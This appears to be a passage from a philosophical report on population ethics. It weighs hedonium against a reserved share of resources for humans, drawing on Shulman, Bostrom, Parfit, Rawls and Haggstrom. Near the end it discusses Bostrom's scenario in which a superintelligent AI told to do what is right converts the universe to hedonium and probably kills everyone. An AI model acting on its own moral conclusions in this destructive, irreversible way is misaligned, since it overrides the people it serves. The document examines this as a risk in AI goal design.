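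The verdict reverses if hedonium consists of minds that last one second, since a second of bliss presumably contains less welfare than a human lifetime. The chooser would then prefer a galaxy of people, and would object even to filling a lifeless galaxy with hedonium, because their whole existence would almost certainly be one pleasant second. Ten billion years contain about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds, so counting ten billion years of bliss as one life makes average welfare about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> times higher than counting each second as a separate life, although the amount of pleasure is the same. There is no settled way to count the individuals in a block of hedonium, so this is a serious problem for any appeal to averages.

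Maximizing average happiness can also endanger a human minority. In *Average Utilitarianisms*, Hurka imagines a world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one man enjoys only 900. The best lives today reach 10 on this scale. One version of average utilitarianism, which adds up the average happiness at each time, requires killing the man because his continued existence would lower every future average. People living on a reserve among much happier minds would be in his position.

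Rawls rejected both the equal chances and the average. As Thomas explains his position, the choosers know too little to assign probabilities to the outcomes. Rawls thought they should instead follow the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. He considered the rule reasonable only when people cannot estimate the chances, care little for gains above a guaranteed minimum, and might otherwise end up with something intolerable.

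If hedonium consists of long-lived minds, maximin seems to protect humanity, however many of those minds there are. The worst position after complete conversion is that of somebody killed in it, perhaps a small child, and leaving people a reserve improves that position. But if every blissful second is a separate individual, a one-second mind is worst off with or without the reserve. Maximin would then rule out making any hedonium, and if some were made anyway, it would rank killing the child and sparing her equally.

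The rule is also hard to believe. As Thomas points out, it implies that no gain, however big and likely, can make up for even a slight risk of ending up slightly worse off. Under maximin, a world where 10<sup>36</sup> people all have a welfare of 1 is better than a world where one of them has 0.99 and the rest have 100.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a compromise that gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* objects that her argument still relies on a version of Harsanyi's equal-chances assumption, which the paper calls untenable. Even if Buchak is right, the extra weight would have to be enormous for the interests of eight billion people to outweigh those of 10<sup>36</sup> other minds.

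### Choosers who may never exist

Shulman suggested also hiding from the choosers whether they will exist. He called this a "super-original position", and noted that a world of a trillion people offers a thousand times as many chances to exist as a world of a billion. Gregory Kavka had made a similar proposal in *Rawls on average and total utility* (1975). As Thomas reports Kavka's proposal, a chooser comparing two outcomes has an equal chance of being anyone who exists in either of them, and never existing has a value of zero.

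Total utilitarianism follows in a few steps. Let there be M possible beings, and suppose that an outcome creates N of them, each with welfare w. The chooser has a chance of N/M of existing and a chance of 1 − N/M of not existing. The expected value is therefore

(N/M) × w + (1 − N/M) × 0 = Nw/M.

M is the same for every outcome being compared, so the outcome with the highest expected value is the one with the largest total welfare, Nw. If welfare differs between the beings, the sum of their welfare replaces Nw and the conclusion is the same.

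The following results use M = 10<sup>36</sup> and the earlier population estimates for the Milky Way. The last row replaces blissful hedonium with very faint pleasures.

| Outcome | Beings created | Welfare of each | Chance of existing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium galaxy | 10<sup>36</sup> | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Human galaxy | 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>−15</sup> | 10<sup>−15</sup> |
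| Galaxy of faint pleasures | 10<sup>36</sup> | 10<sup>−14</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>−14</sup> |

The hedonium galaxy is 10<sup>16</sup> times as good for the chooser as the human one, because it offers ten times the welfare per mind and 10<sup>15</sup> times the chance of existing. A larger M would lower every figure in proportion and would not change the ranking. An infinite M would make the chance of existing zero in any finite galaxy, which is a reason to count only beings who exist in at least one of the outcomes, as Kavka did.

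A small reserve fares no better here than under utilitarianism. On the earlier estimate, eight billion people using 10,000 watts each would displace about two trillion simulated minds. If each of those minds had a welfare of 10, the reserve would lower the chooser's expected value by about 2 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. This loss is negligible, but a chooser who maximises expected value would still reject the reserve.

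The galaxy of faint pleasures is the repugnant conclusion in the form of a gamble. The chooser prefers the certainty of an almost imperceptible pleasure to a 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of a human life. The conclusion may seem less repugnant in this form, since few people would give up something certain for such odds. Thomas notes that to avoid it altogether, one would have to hold that a good enough life is worth pursuing however small the chance of getting it, or that the two prospects cannot be compared.

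Shulman also mentioned hiding the choosers' values from them, including their preference for pleasure over pain. Such choosers would have no particular reason to want hedonium. The argument for hedonium therefore needs a veil that hides whether the choosers will exist but still lets them know that pleasure is what matters.

### What a chance of not existing is worth

The whole derivation depends on giving non-existence a value of zero. Thomas calls the underlying problem, how good a prospect is for someone who might never exist under it, the "risky existential question".

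If never existing has a definite value c for a person, which need not be zero, the chooser can weigh it like any other outcome. Outcomes then rank by N(w − c), a view known as critical-level utilitarianism. A c above 10 would make our hedonium bad, but human lives with a welfare of 1 would then be even worse. Thomas finds it close to inconsistent to say that a life is worth living but worse for the person living it than never existing.

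Many philosophers deny that non-existence can be better or worse for anyone. The simplest way to extend their view to risks is to treat two prospects as incomparable whenever they give a person different chances of existing. Someone behind the veil could then rank outcomes only if they had the same expected population, and so could not compare 10<sup>36</sup> hedonium minds with 10<sup>21</sup> people. This would avoid the utilitarian verdict against human beings, but it would not support keeping part of the galaxy for them.

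Thomas thinks that the simple extension is too strong, and illustrates this with a vitamin that a woman could take in early pregnancy. If she takes it, there is a 95% chance that a child, Jill, will be born and have a very happy life. If she doesn't, the chance that Jill will be born is 95.01%, but Jill's life will be mediocre. Taking the vitamin seems obviously better for Jill. If the happy life is worth 10, the mediocre one 1 and non-existence 0, the expected values are 9.5 with the vitamin and 0.9501 without it. On the strict view, however, the two options are incomparable.

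A more moderate view, which Thomas calls conditionalism, says that a prospect is exactly as good for people as it would be if they were sure to exist. This view handles the vitamin case well. It also fits another of Thomas's examples, in which someone can either incubate a frozen embryo or toss a coin to decide whether to do so, and any child would have a welfare of 10. Many people, including Thomas, think that neither option is better for the child. But if non-existence has a value of zero, the coin toss is only half as good for the child.

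But conditionalism leads back to averages, and so to hedonium if its minds are happier than people. It also makes the chooser strangely indifferent to the risk that those minds would feel nothing. Suppose they have only a one-in-a-million chance of feeling anything. If they feel nothing, no conscious beings exist in the hedonium galaxy, and a conditionalist ignores that possibility. The gamble is therefore just as attractive to a conditionalist as hedonium that is sure to work. Ordinary total utilitarians would consider it only one-millionth as good.

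Thomas describes another route to total or critical-level utilitarianism. One can say that Jill's existence would make the world better without being better *for Jill*, and then rank outcomes by that kind of value. The mathematics works as before. But anyone who thinks that adding happy beings is neutral will reject the claim about Jill's existence, so this version of the argument can persuade only people who already accept the disputed premise about uncreated beings.

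### Whether anyone could be hedonium

Another objection is that the choosers cannot imagine being some of the beings they might turn out to be. Shulman noted that some people find "what if I had been a minnow" an ill-posed question. It is even harder to imagine being a pleasure program with no memory, personality or sense of itself, because a minnow at least has a body and a life.

Imagining that one never exists may be harder. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, accepted that we can picture a history in which we were never born. But he argued that we cannot suppose that in the *actual* history of the world we might turn out never to exist, so we cannot ask what it would be rational to choose on that supposition.

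Kavka had suggested avoiding this difficulty by having the chooser act as a guardian for an unknown client who may never exist, much as people make choices for the sake of descendants they may never have. The guardian need not imagine being the client. Thomas goes further and drops the chooser, since the principle is only about which prospects are good for an individual.

This answers the objection about imagination, but a guardian has something to protect only if a pleasure program can have a good of its own. That reopens the earlier dispute about whether pleasure must be part of a life to count as a good.

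### Whether the choosers may know that they exist

The utilitarian's best reply to those who exclude possible beings from the choice is that doing so biases it. As Parfit noted, choosers who know that they are men are not impartial about a principle that would disadvantage women. A choice about hedonium affects who exists, so choosers who know that they will exist seem biased in the same way. Kavka likewise objected that Rawls's version favours existing people over those who might exist.

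Parfit did not conclude that we should add possible beings. He thought that this method has no place in questions about how many people there should be, since we cannot imagine what impartiality would require. He used two hells to illustrate the problem with letting choosers know that they will exist. In the first, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In the second, ten million suffer equally intense agony for a day less. A selfish chooser who is sure to be in one of them would pick the second, although it contains almost a million times as much suffering. This veil makes the number of blissful minds irrelevant, which a contractualist might welcome, but it also makes the number of tortured minds irrelevant.

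Rawls had different reasons for leaving possible beings out. In *A Theory of Justice*, he wrote that imagining an assembly of everyone who could ever live would "stretch fantasy too far", and that the thought experiment would stop being a natural guide to intuition. That is a weak reason, since we already have to imagine choosers who don't know their own sex or century. His theory is also about fair terms of cooperation among persons, and he did not think its method could settle how we ought to treat other animals. On that understanding, even existing hedonium would have no place behind the veil, because it could not live by principles.

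The analogy with women is also imperfect, because women exist and have to live with the principle the men choose, whereas hedonium that nobody makes bears no burden. Finneron-Burns argued the same about people who are never created. But this reason for excluding hedonium comes from outside the veil, and we cannot use the veil itself to decide whom to include.

### How sure the choosers have to be

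The choosers do not have to be *certain* that they are living people in order to protect them. Suppose that p is the chance of being one of the eight billion people now alive, and that otherwise the chooser is equally likely to be any of 10<sup>36</sup> possible minds. A reserve of 10,000 watts per person improves a living person's prospects by g and displaces two trillion minds, each with a welfare of v. The reserve is worth having if

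p × g > (1 − p) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>/10<sup>36</sup>) × v.

If g and v are equal, p must be greater than 2 × 10<sup>−24</sup>. If the chooser had an equal chance of being any of the beings, p would be about 8 × 10<sup>−27</sup>, which is 250 times too low. If each displaced mind had ten times as much to gain as a person, p would be 2,500 times too low. A veil argument therefore supports a reserve for human beings only if it makes the chooser more likely to be human than equal chances would, by a factor at least as large as the welfare the reserve displaces for each unit it gives them.

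Choosers who admit that they are probably living people would almost always satisfy this condition. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance is more than enough for the small reserve. It would not be enough for a whole star, which could run 10<sup>25</sup> minds, unless the star improved each person's life by more than ten times the welfare of one of those minds. Choosers certain that they were alive now would take every star that could benefit them at all.

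Anyone who uses the veil of ignorance to defend keeping part of the galaxy for human beings must explain why the odds should favour living people. Before the hedonium is made, they can answer that uncreated minds have nothing to lose. Once it exists, they need another answer, such as that only beings capable of following principles belong behind the veil. That would also exclude infants and most animals unless someone chose on their behalf, and a guardian who could choose for an infant could presumably choose for hedonium too.

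## How much a longer life is worth to the person who lives it

Shulman suggests that a joyless future "might be OK" if living people kept a small share of the resources. This holds only if more resources would soon stop improving their lives. His premise that lifespan has diminishing marginal utility is plausible, but the size of a fair reserve depends almost entirely on how quickly added years lose their value, which the premise doesn't settle.

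### Whether the value has to fall

Bostrom also asked, in the 2003 paper that supplied the population estimates used earlier, how much people alive today would gain from access to astronomical resources. Once a person's basic needs are met, more money adds less and less to their well-being, and Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less. But advanced technology might convert resources into well-being in new ways, by greatly expanding people's minds or prolonging their subjective lives indefinitely. Bostrom found it "by no means clear" that the value of extra healthy years and greater mental powers must fall sharply beyond some level. If that value doesn't fall sharply, even a 1% chance of living to enjoy those resources would be worth an astronomical amount to someone alive now.

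The Gates example is weaker evidence for Shulman's premise than it first appears, because it concerns spending within a life of ordinary length. No billionaire has yet been able to use money to extend their life by a century.

### A curve for the value of years

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) quantifies how the value of extra years falls. Bostrom asks when people alive today should want someone to launch a superintelligent AI that might either end ageing or kill everyone. He assumes that without it they have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, their risk of death falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Their life expectancy is then roughly 1,400 years. If every year is worth the same, 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40, and people should prefer launching immediately to never launching as long as the risk of universal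 death is below 97%.

Most people do not seem to value years this way. As Bostrom notes, few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot. He represents this reluctance with a standard formula from economics called constant relative risk aversion:

u(L) = L<sup>1−g</sup>/(1 − g).

Here L is the length of a life, u is its value to the person living it, and g is the curvature, which measures how quickly extra years lose value. If g is 0, every year is worth the same. If g is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm of L replaces it. The value of one more year is proportional to L<sup>−g</sup>, so doubling the length of a life multiplies the value of the next year by 2<sup>−g</sup>. With g = 0.26, which Bostrom takes from health economics as a typical figure, that value falls by about 16%. It falls by half with g = 1 and by three-quarters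 with g = 2.

A curvature of 0.26 makes little difference to the choice about superintelligence. It makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, and the highest acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 93%. Someone with this curvature would refuse the coin flip but would take the same gamble if the chance of winning were above 60%.

### What a ten-thousandth of the resources is worth

Suppose people receive 0.01% of the available resources instead of all of them, and their lifespans grow in proportion to what they receive. For any g below 1, the smaller share is worth about 0.0001<sup>1−g</sup> as much as the whole. With g = 0.26, that is 0.0001<sup>0.74</sup>, or about 0.1%.

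For the logarithm and steeper curves, the answer also depends on where the scale starts. We count gains above what people consume now, and stipulate that the whole is 10<sup>24</sup> times that amount. The Milky Way could supply roughly this much. If its stars all shone like the Sun, eight billion people would get about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> watts each, which is 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> times the 10,000 watts an American uses today. A share of 0.01% would be 10<sup>20</sup> times current consumption, so on a logarithmic curve it is worth 20/24 as much as the whole, or about 83%.

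| Curvature | Value of 0.01% of the resources, relative to all of them | Value of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.26 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 63% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 83% | 92% |
| 2 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

These calculations are this report's own, not Bostrom's. They show that diminishing value is not enough for Shulman's conclusion. With g = 0.5, each extra year is worth less than the one before, but someone with a ten-thousandth of the resources still gets only a hundredth of the value they could have had. A small share can give people nearly everything they could want only if the value of extra years falls at least about as fast as on a logarithmic curve.

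Even a logarithmic curve may flatten too slowly for the billion-year lives that Shulman described to have most of the value of much longer ones. If people could store the galaxy's light and use it slowly, ten billion years of starlight would support each of eight billion people for about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> years. A billion-year life is seven orders of magnitude longer than a century, while the longer life would be nearly 32 orders of magnitude longer than a century. On the logarithmic curve, the billion-year life would be worth only about 22% as much as the longer one. A curvature of 1.1 would raise that figure to 80%, and a curvature of 2 to almost 100%.

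The lower curvatures also have strange implications. With g = 0.26, someone guaranteed 0.01% of the resources, enough for 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> years of life, should be willing to trade it for a 1-in-900 chance of getting everything, even if losing meant immediate death. Hardly anyone would do this, which suggests that 0.26 is too low for lives of that length. But a curvature of 1 or more cannot be right for very short lives, because the formula then gives a life of no length an infinitely negative value, and no reward could justify the slightest risk of immediate death. People accept such risks whenever they cross a road, so their actual curve may well be gentle over the first century and steeper later.

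### What the surveys measured

The figure of 0.26 comes from research on lives of ordinary length. To value treatments that add different numbers of years, health economists ask people to choose between longer and healthier lives. Bostrom reports that their estimates of g typically lie between 0.15 and 0.35.

For one such study, *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,300 members of the Spanish public. One group judged how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in each of various states of ill health. The researchers used those answers to predict how a second group would trade periods of illness and health within the first year of a ten-year life. Predictions that assumed all years had equal value were significantly wrong for 34 of the 41 health states. A curvature of 0.35 worked best,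 with significant errors for only nine.

That is good evidence that people don't value years equally, but nobody in the survey was thinking about a second century, let alone a billionth year. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether people value later years less because they will already have had many, as Shulman's premise requires, or because those years are further away.

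The evidence from gambles is ambiguous too. *Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013) measured people's attitudes to probability separately from the value they placed on years of life, and found that this value rose almost in proportion to the number of years added. People were cautious about gambles that could lengthen their lives because they were pessimistic about the odds. Someone might therefore refuse Bostrom's coin flip even if they valued the extra years as much as the years they already expect.

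Bostrom's paper also illustrates how little we can learn from the data about very long lives. He checks his results with a second curve, (1 − e<sup>−0.004L</sup>)/0.004, which has a ceiling. He reports that formulas of this type usually fit the survey data less well, but that the two curves lead to broadly similar recommendations in the scenarios he examines. For lives measured in billions of years, however, the first curve makes 0.01% of the resources worth about 0.1% as much as the whole, while the second makes it worth practically as much as the whole, because a life of 1,000 years already has 98% of the greatest possible value.

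The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that such a model captures what people want. He thinks that if you asked an average person what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than name a percentage. He also criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and argues that nobody should take such a risk unless a solid majority of the world's population supports it. A contractualist should take both complaints seriously. If the terms have to be acceptable to living people, a curve fitted to other people's answers about back pain and migraine is a poor substitute for asking them.

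### Discounting the future

Most of Bostrom's models also discount the future at 3% a year, so a year of life counts for less the further in the future it is. The discount reflects only impatience, since the models account for the risk of dying separately. With a constant discount rate, a life of L years is worth (1 − e<sup>−0.03L</sup>)/0.03 present years, which never exceeds 1/0.03, or about 33, however long the life. The first century provides 95% of this maximum, and the first 154 years provide 99%. A billion-year life is worth only about 5% more than a hundred-year life.

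Discounting affects the results much more than curvature does. In the choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, a 3% discount rate alone lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom applies the curvature only after discounting, and by then the total is only 65 present years, even if life after the launch is twice as good as life now. He therefore never applies the curvature of 0.26 to anything close to a billion years.

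A discount rate would justify far too much, though it might seem to give Shulman everything he needs. By that measure, a contract that gave everyone 154 good years and then let machines kill them would offer people 99% of what they could want. But those people would surely object at the end of the 154 years, because the rest of their lives would once again be worth up to 33 years to them. On Scanlon's theory, that objection would count as much as one made today.

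Discounting human lives but not hedonium would also be arbitrary. At a discount rate of 3% a year, ten billion years of bliss are worth only 33 times as much as the first year, so the utilitarian's astronomical totals would shrink as well. Bostrom noted in 2003 that utilitarians commonly consider it inappropriate to discount moral goods this way.

### Running out of reasons to live

A better argument for steep decline is that a person might eventually have nothing left to live for. Bernard Williams made this argument in a 1973 essay about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. She has taken an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a person of her character has already happened to her. She has become bored and cold, and in the end she refuses another dose.

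Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. Some, such as the desire for food or a warm bed, assume that one will be alive. Others, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up, give one a reason to stay alive. He thought that a person with a fixed character would eventually run out of the desires that make life worth continuing. A person whose character kept changing might find new ones, but it would be unclear why the person alive today should look forward to satisfying them.

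If Williams is right, the value of another year falls to zero within centuries, a steeper decline than any in the table above. A reserve that lasted a few thousand years would then be ample, and Shulman's billion-year lives would be a burden unless people could choose when to end them.

John Martin Fischer gave the best-known reply when he pointed out that many pleasures are repeatable. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove they can has no reason to climb it again, but a good meal or a favourite piece of music can be enjoyed again after a while. A person who moved between enough of these pleasures might never tire of them. Elina is also unusually unlucky for an immortal, because she has to keep changing her name and outlives the people she knows.

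According to what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, about seventy years are enough for a full human life, and more add little. He suspects that people who find this plausible are thinking of the illness, loneliness and lost abilities that now accompany old age. Even with those disadvantages, many old people want more time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Bostrom sees no reason why life should stop being valuable after seventy if people had youthful bodies and their friends and families were still alive.

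This is convincing about age seventy but tells us little about age seventy million. The replies to Williams also create a difficulty for Shulman, who wanted the people in his reserve to have long lives full of reward. Anything that prevented boredom, whether repeatable pleasures or changes to the brain, would also keep later years valuable and so strengthen these people's claim to more resources.

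### The Century of Ecstasy

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit compared two futures he might have. In the Century of Ecstasy, he would live another hundred years of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, he would live forever, but his life would always be barely worth living, with no pleasures except muzak and potatoes. Each day of the Drab Eternity would have the same small value, so adding up the days implies that it would eventually become the better life. Parfit thought the Century of Ecstasy would be better, however long the other life lasted, and expected many people to agree.

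One could explain this preference by supposing that the total value of drab years has an upper limit. If the first drab year were worth 1 unit and each later year were worth 1% less than the one before, the whole eternity would be worth only 100 units, and a single ecstatic year might be worth more than that. Parfit instead held that each drab day would keep its value, but that no amount of this value could be as good for him as the Century of Ecstasy. This is close to John Stuart Mill's claim that some pleasures are higher in kind, which Henry Sidgwick rejected because he thought every comparison of quality must come down to quantity.

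Parfit's example supports Shulman less than it seems to. It suggests that length cannot make up for poor quality, but people choosing between a small reserve and a large one could have an excellent life in either. They would be choosing between a century of ecstasy and a billion years of it, and most would presumably prefer the billion years.

The claim about quality also faces a difficulty that Parfit recognised. Music declines in quality fairly smoothly from Mozart to muzak, since Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on. Suppose a person could, at each step down, accept slightly worse music in return for a life a thousand times as long. Each exchange looks worthwhile, but a long enough series of them leads to the Drab Eternity. To stop the series, one has to say that at some point a small loss of quality outweighs any gain in length.

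### Becoming someone else

A person who lives for a million years may eventually share no memories, projects or character traits with their earlier self. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that such psychological connections are what matter in survival, not some further fact about being the same person. He wrote that accepting this view made him less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about the lives of others.

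If people's concern for their future fades as their psychological connections to it weaken, the value of a long life has an upper limit. Suppose a person loses half of their remaining connections every thousand years and cares about each future year in proportion to the connections that remain. An endless life would then be worth about 1,440 years of full concern. This is mathematically the same as applying a discount rate of 0.07% a year, but the reason for discounting is better because it doesn't depend on impatience.

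Still, many people care a great deal about futures in which they will have changed almost beyond recognition. Few adults remember being three, but a three-year-old's parents would be horrified to hear that their child had no stake in life after thirty. People might also welcome changing gradually and for good reasons. Bostrom imagines that rejuvenated people could be "like children again", with much more life ahead of them than behind them.

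Fading connections would affect versions of contractualism differently. In a bargain struck today, a small reserve might satisfy people who cared little about their distant successors. Under Scanlon's theory, whoever is alive in a million years will have a complaint against being killed then, regardless of how much the original person cared. We could even regard that later individual as a new person who has only recently come into existence and has most of a life ahead.

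### Larger minds

The arguments for steep decline so far concern the number of years, but people could also use resources to make each year better. Bostrom's suggestion that they could expand their mental capacities is the most serious challenge to Shulman's conclusion. A person who needed 10,000 watts could use only a minute fraction of a star's output. But if that person's mind grew until it needed the whole star, and then a thousand stars, they could keep benefiting from more resources long after extra years had lost their appeal.

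People would put resources to their best use, so the value of extra resources would fall no faster than it does in the best use available. Suppose the value of extra years falls steeply, with a curvature of 2, but the value of enlarging one's mind falls gently, with a curvature of 0.26. A ten-thousandth of the resources would then be worth only about 0.1% as much as all of them. Discounting future years does not prevent this either. At a 3% discount rate, a life of any length is worth at most 33 present years of the same quality, but if each year could be a billion times better, that limit would be a billion times higher.

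Shulman therefore needs the value of *resources* to fall steeply as a person gets more of them, and the diminishing marginal utility of lifespan does not guarantee that it will. He could reply that few people want to become a mind the size of a star, or that someone who did so would no longer be the same person. Both replies seem reasonable for people who would be content with a long and recognisably human life. They are less convincing for anyone who would welcome the change and could keep their memories and commitments throughout. That person would become one of the super-beneficiaries that Shulman and Bostrom describe, with both the strong claim of an existing person and a utility monster's enormous capacity to benefit from resources.

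### Why the premise does not persuade a total utilitarian

For a strict hedonist, an hour of pleasure is worth the same whether it comes at the start of a life or after a billion years. Later years can be worth less only if the pleasure fades, perhaps through boredom. The hedonist would then have a reason to cure the boredom or give the resources to a mind that isn't bored, but not to leave the rest of the galaxy unused.

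Other total utilitarians could accept that each added year is worth less than the one before to the person who lives it. But this weakens the case for human beings, because a new being starts at the beginning of the curve, where years are worth the most. Suppose a given amount of energy could support either one person for a billion years or a million people for a thousand years each. If all years have equal value, the two options are equally good. With a curvature of 0.26, the million shorter lives are together worth about 36 times as much as the single long one. On Bostrom's second curve, which has a ceiling, they are worth about 980,000 times as much. The faster the value of extra years falls, the less a person loses by accepting a small share, and the more a utilitarian gains by giving the rest to someone new.

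With a curvature of 0.26, dividing the energy among more lives would always increase total value, so the best population would consist of an immense number of extremely short lives. Division stops being worthwhile only if creating each being uses resources or if a life must reach some minimum length to be worth living. If value is zero at that minimum and rises with the logarithm of length from there, the best length is about 2.7 times the minimum. For example, a utilitarian who thought that lives became worth living only after ten years would fill the galaxy with people who lived to about 27.

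Bostrom gives two reasons for preferring to give an extra year to someone whose life would otherwise be short. That person may benefit more from the year, just as a poor person may benefit more from a hundred dollars than a rich person. They may also have a stronger claim to it because they are worse off overall. A total utilitarian accepts the first reason and applies it to beings who do not exist yet, while a utilitarian with a person-affecting view applies it only among those who will exist anyway. Once those beings have nearly everything that could benefit them, the person-affecting utilitarian has little reason to care what happens to the remaining stars, and so can agree with Shulman.

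Contractualists can safely use Shulman's premise only if they also exclude complaints from possible people. Beard and Kaczmarek thought Scanlon's theory could allow such complaints. If it does, someone who has already lived for a million years and wants another million might have a weaker complaint than a possible person who could live for a century but would otherwise never exist.

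## What a reserved share costs

Any star kept for people could have been turned into hedonium instead, however much they benefit from it. Bostrom addressed this tradeoff in *Superintelligence* by proposing to convert everything within reach except the Milky Way.

### Keeping one galaxy

The proposal comes from a discussion of what goal to give an AI far more intelligent than any person. One option is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is, since it might succeed where human philosophers have failed. Bostrom worried that morality might not be in our interest. Suppose the AI discovers that an act is permissible only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. It might then turn the whole accessible universe into hedonium, which would probably kill everyone. Telling the AI only to avoid wrongdoing would not help,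 because on this theory any act short of the best is wrong.

Bostrom was reluctant to accept that sacrifice. He pointed out that the AI could achieve a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)" if it left us a preserve the size of the Milky Way. Hedonium would still fill a hundred billion galaxies, while humans and other animals could thrive in the preserve for billions of years and perhaps develop into "beatific posthuman spirits". The preserve would be one galaxy in 20 billion on Ord's later estimate.

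Bostrom admitted that anyone who prefers the preserve, as he was inclined to, does not have an "unconditional lexically dominant preference" for acting permissibly. A person with this preference would consider their own survival only when choosing between morally permissible options. Bostrom thought that someone could lack this preference and still place great weight on morality.

### Haggstrom's objection

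Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, denied that this was possible. He imagined Bostrom writing the last lines of the AI's program and choosing between converting everything and converting everything except the Milky Way. The other galaxies become hedonium either way, so the choice is only about the Milky Way. It might hold 10<sup>24</sup> beings who thrive for trillions of years if spared, or 10<sup>45</sup> even happier beings for about as long if converted. If the utilitarian theory in the example is true, choosing the smaller population would be far worse than every other immoral act in human history.

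Haggstrom thought that dismissing the loss as a small fraction was no better than excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive and well. But he was not arguing for complete conversion. He shared Bostrom's preference for the preserve, did not know what he would do if the choice were his, and conceded that he might be tempted by the fractional argument too. He objected only to the claim that someone who chose the preserve could be placing great weight on morality.

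Haggstrom's larger number is probably too high for minds like ours. It would require each star to run 10<sup>34</sup> minds, a billion times as many as in the earlier estimate, on about 40 billionths of a watt each. But the objection doesn't depend on that number. If people filled the Milky Way with habitats and used 10,000 watts each, there would be about 4 × 10<sup>33</sup> of them. By the earlier estimate, the same starlight could run 250 times as many simulated minds.

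The loss also depends on how people live in the preserve. If Bostrom's posthuman spirits ran on computers as efficiently as other simulated minds, the Milky Way could hold 10<sup>36</sup> of them. The loss would then be only the difference between their happiness and that of hedonium. A utilitarian would still object, but if the spirits were half as happy as hedonium, the loss would be half of the galaxy's potential pleasure instead of nearly all of it.

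### Fractions and absolute amounts

Bostrom (2011) had already explained in *Infinite Ethics* why someone who adds up value should ignore fractions. He imagined that a hundred thousand other planets had suffered holocausts of their own. The one on Earth would then be a tiny part of all that suffering, but it would have destroyed just as many lives. He wrote that we should judge our acts by "what difference they make in absolute terms".

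The two passages can be reconciled, because the earlier one describes how to add up value, while *Superintelligence* describes a person who cares about morality and other things. Suppose this person gives morality a weight of w and their own interests a weight of 1 − w, and scores each from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best available result. The preserve lowers the moral score by 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> and raises the personal score from 0 to nearly 1. The person could therefore give morality 99.99999999% of the weight and still keep the Milky Way.

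But the same scale would justify almost anything. If happy beings already filled all 20 billion galaxies, destroying one galaxy would lower the moral score by the same 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. A person who gave morality half the weight could justify destroying it for any benefit worth more than a 20-billionth of everything they could want. A scale on which every wrong counts for less as the universe grows gives morality very little weight in practice, so Haggstrom seems right about the fractional argument.

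Haggstrom's comparison with murder is less secure. Murder takes the life of someone who already exists, whereas the preserve only prevents new minds from existing. A total utilitarian regards the two losses as equivalent, and he could rely on this because his example assumes that such a theory is true. But someone who thinks uncreated beings have no complaint can accept his arithmetic and reject the comparison.

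In *Superintelligence 24*, an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter led by Grace (2015), one participant was "mildly shocked" by Haggstrom's objection. The participant argued that people who had filled more than 99.9% of the universe with good would hardly be monsters for asking to keep their own small galaxy. This is an appeal to what people deserve, which utilitarians recognise only as a way to encourage good behaviour. Outside utilitarianism, it has some force. Keeping the Milky Way is more like a surgeon taking a holiday than killing a patient. If she had already saved a thousand patients, most people would let her take the holiday even if someone died for want of an operation, though she still may not kill the next patient.

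The same participant suggested that the universe might be infinite, in which case a finite loss would make no difference to the total. Another member of the group replied that no finite action would then matter. Bostrom had made the same point about theories that add up value, which seem to imply that causing a holocaust in an infinite universe is no worse than preventing one. He thought no theory with this implication could be acceptable. He considered repairing such theories by counting only the value our own acts cause. Haggstrom's comparison would then apply again, because the choice would again be about what happens in the Milky Way.

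### Three ways to divide the resources

Shulman and Bostrom compared three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They estimated that the split is about 99.99% as good for a total utilitarian as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and that it may be more than 90% as desirable from an ordinary human perspective as giving humans everything. They gave no utilitarian score for giving humans everything, but if the same energy yields 250 times as much welfare in digital minds, that policy would be 0.4% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything.

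| Policy | Value to a total utilitarian | Value from an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|
| All to humans | 0.4% | 100% |
| All to super-beneficiaries | 100% | 0% |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 99.99% | over 90% |

The zero assumes that humans who receive nothing die. The 90% figure depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. It would be 83% on the logarithmic curve used earlier, and only 0.1% on the gentler curve from health economics. Shulman and Bostrom based the 90% on the astronomical wealth that digital minds could create. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) give a smaller example in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, where the economy grows until 5% of it can provide everyone with $40,000 a year, along with futuristic health care and entertainment. They argue that a small fraction of such an economy could nearly satisfy many values with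 diminishing returns. But $40,000 a year is a negligible fraction of what a share of a galaxy could provide, so their example helps little in judging whether people would miss the other 99.99%.

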